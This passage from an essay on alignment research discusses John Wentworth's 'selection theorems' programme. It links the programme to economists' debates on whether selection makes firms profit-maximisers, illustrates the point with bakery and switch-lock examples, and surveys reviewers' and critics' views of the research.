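Economists had a similar debate in the mid-twentieth century. They modelled firms as maximising profits, and critics complained that managers don't make the necessary calculations. Armen Alchian replied in *Uncertainty, Evolution and Economic Theory* (1950) that they don't have to. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where there will still be traffic later. Observers may even praise the travellers on that road for their foresight.

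Alchian added that a firm needs only positive profits to survive, not the highest possible profits. Milton Friedman went further in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), arguing that firms are unlikely to stay in business for long unless they behave roughly as if they were maximising returns. Natural selection would then support the assumption that firms maximise returns, whatever managers think they are doing.

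The economist Sidney Winter objected in 1964 that Friedman's argument works only under conditions Friedman had not stated. Some firms must already behave in the best way and continue to do so, and profitable firms must expand. Wentworth's premises for applying a coherence theorem are much the same. Winter also pointed out that selection rewards what firms do in the conditions they actually meet. A habit that maximises profits at today's prices may stop doing so when prices change, and the growth of successful firms is one thing that changes them.

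Suppose a loaf costs $1 to bake and sells for $3. On a normal day a bakery has 100 customers, and on a slow day it has 50. One bakery always makes 100 loaves. Another pays $20 a day for a perfect forecast and makes as many loaves as it can sell.

| Share of slow days | Average daily profit from habit | Average daily profit from forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 | $180 |
| 20% | $170 | $160 |
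| 40% | $140 | $140 |
| 60% | $110 | $120 |

If slow days are rare, competition favours the bakery that doesn't forecast demand. An economist who assumed that the owner had weighed the cost of forecasts against their benefits would correctly predict how much bread the surviving bakery makes. But nobody could learn how to forecast demand by studying that bakery. Friedman needed only the prediction, whereas Demski and Garrabrant want to understand the reasoning.

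### Would stronger selection produce ideal reasoners?

Selection has acted on bacteria for billions of years, yet, like the bakery that relies on habit, *E. coli* still finds its food by swimming and tumbling, presumably because this works well enough. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth mentions that organisms that stay in one place don't usually develop brains, and asks whether this could become a general theorem. Such a theorem would help show when selection fails to produce general reasoning. The pattern also suggests that selection has to be varied as well as strong to produce it, much as Nayebi's agents need to remember only the distinctions that their tests require.

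Different selection processes may also converge on different behaviour. In Newcomb's problem, training that compares actions favours taking both boxes, while competition between policies favours taking one. Someone who wanted to learn the ideal choice from the agents that survive selection would first have to decide which process to trust.

In a LessWrong review of *Selection Theorems*, the user DragonGod is more optimistic about limits. He expects the properties that selection favours in the limit to become more reliable as systems grow. He compares selection theorems to a result about sorting. A program that sorts a list by comparing two items at a time must distinguish every possible starting order. Ten items can come in 3,628,800 orders, and in the worst case each comparison rules out no more than half of those that remain, so the program needs at least 22 comparisons, whatever computer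 runs it. DragonGod hopes for guarantees about AI systems that depend just as little on how engineers build them.

The analogy with sorting is limited, because the sorting result covers every program that sorts correctly by comparisons, including bad ones. A result about the limit of selection applies to a real system only if selection has brought it close to that limit.

Training may never get close, because gradient descent moves in small steps. A commenter on *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's latest annual account of his research, expects training to find a complicated solution only if the solution comes in small pieces that each improve performance. The commenter had not worked out the mathematics or tested this. A lock with 20 switches that opens for only one of its 1,048,576 settings shows how much such pieces could matter. Someone who gets no feedback until the lock opens may have to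 try every setting. If the lock clicks whenever one of its four groups of five switches is right, opening it takes at most 4 × 32 = 128 attempts.

The commenter's example of a task that doesn't break into pieces is a parity problem. Suppose a light is on whenever an odd number of three particular switches are on, and a network has to discover which switches matter. If all settings are equally common, a network that has found two of the three still predicts the light correctly only half the time, no better than if it had found none. Parts of good reasoning might be like this. For example, nobody has shown whether half of a correct theory of counterfactuals would help an agent, or whether it would need the whole theory to do any better.

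Even a selection process that reached its limit would produce agents that were ideal only by its own measure of success. Evolution selects for descendants, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that some of its products have come to understand evolution and at times manipulate it. A couple who use contraception so that they can travel may be reasoning well about what they want. Judged by number of descendants, they are making a mistake, but few people would define rationality that way.

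If goals and reasoning are separate, selection for the wrong goal may still produce good reasoning. This is plausible for beliefs, since accurate ones help with almost any goal. In the complete markets that Blume and Easley studied, accurate beliefs helped people survive whatever their attitude to risk. It is harder to draw the same conclusion about choices. If a bettor with a 60% chance of winning stakes 20% of her wealth, we can't tell from her survival whether she is correctly maximising her expected log wealth or trying to maximise her expected wealth and getting it badly wrong.

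### How researchers have judged the programme

Reviewers on LessWrong were mostly enthusiastic. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called *Selection Theorems* one of the most useful directions in the foundations of alignment because it applies directly to machine learning. Shah was more interested in studying particular ways of developing advanced AI, but thought the programme would be more useful than some other alignment proposals he had seen.

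DragonGod considered the selection theorems programme the most promising research of its kind, but his review asked for theorems about "artifacts", his word for whatever optimisation produces, instead of agents. He proposed theorems about what a process produces when it optimises for a given objective, and theorems that work backwards from a product, such as a brain, to the objectives that could have produced it. These would suit subsystem alignment, where the danger is that a search may find something unexpected. They would also take the programme further from decision theory, because an artifact doesn't have to make choices.

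In the AXRP interview, Wentworth said that "selection theorems" was a bad name. He also thought that researchers still lacked the right definition of modularity, one of the main properties he wanted to explain. He expects theorists who start with the wrong concept to end up with weak theorems that require many assumptions.

About two years after the programme began, Thomas Kwa, who had offered the prize for work on agent structure, wrote that he had seen little research on selection theorems. He valued the programme's lesson that any argument about coherence should ultimately be an argument about selection, but wondered whether the problem was too hard for the field at that stage. Much more work has appeared since then, including the world-model theorems of Richens, Nayebi and others and the 2026 studies of how traits spread during training. This work mostly concerns what information capable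 agents must have and what training rewards. Wentworth's larger question about what kind of thing a goal or an agent is has received fewer answers.

Wentworth now approaches that question mainly through natural abstractions. *The Plan* describes two ways to find them. The first is to study physical systems directly. In a box of gas, collisions soon wipe out almost all information about individual molecules, so any observer, human or not, can make predictions only from a few quantities such as the total energy. The second is to look for general laws about how patterns in the world shape trained or evolved systems, and use those laws to learn about the world by examining the inside of a neural network. This second approach continues the search for selection theorems under another name, and Wentworth considers it wide open. One critic replied that he was trying to build a general theory from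 too few examples, and that concepts such as humour may depend on having a human-like mind.

Altair, whose group studies the agent structure problem, doesn't share Wentworth's reliance on real systems. In *Agent foundations* (2025), he writes that he has never felt the need to run an experiment. He thinks researchers already have enough information about agents and only need to understand it, much as Alan Turing could work out the theory of computation without building a computer. He also argued that existing AI models didn't yet show the behaviour he wanted to explain.

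In a long reply to his essay, a critic asked why anyone should trust a theory of agents that can't be checked against people or current AI. The critic thought that computation might be unusually easy to formalise, and that the many elegant theories that came to nothing are forgotten. Another commenter pointed out that most experiments are forgotten too, and that thought experiments led Einstein and Galileo to some of their most important ideas. Experiments have already proved useful on at least some of Altair's questions. For example, the work on the Sokoban network bears directly on the structure he hopes to prove that agents have.

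Demski still works on the designer's question of how an ideal agent should reason. His 2025 theorems on trust, with Hsia and Rapoport, hold whether or not a selection process has ever produced the agents they describe.
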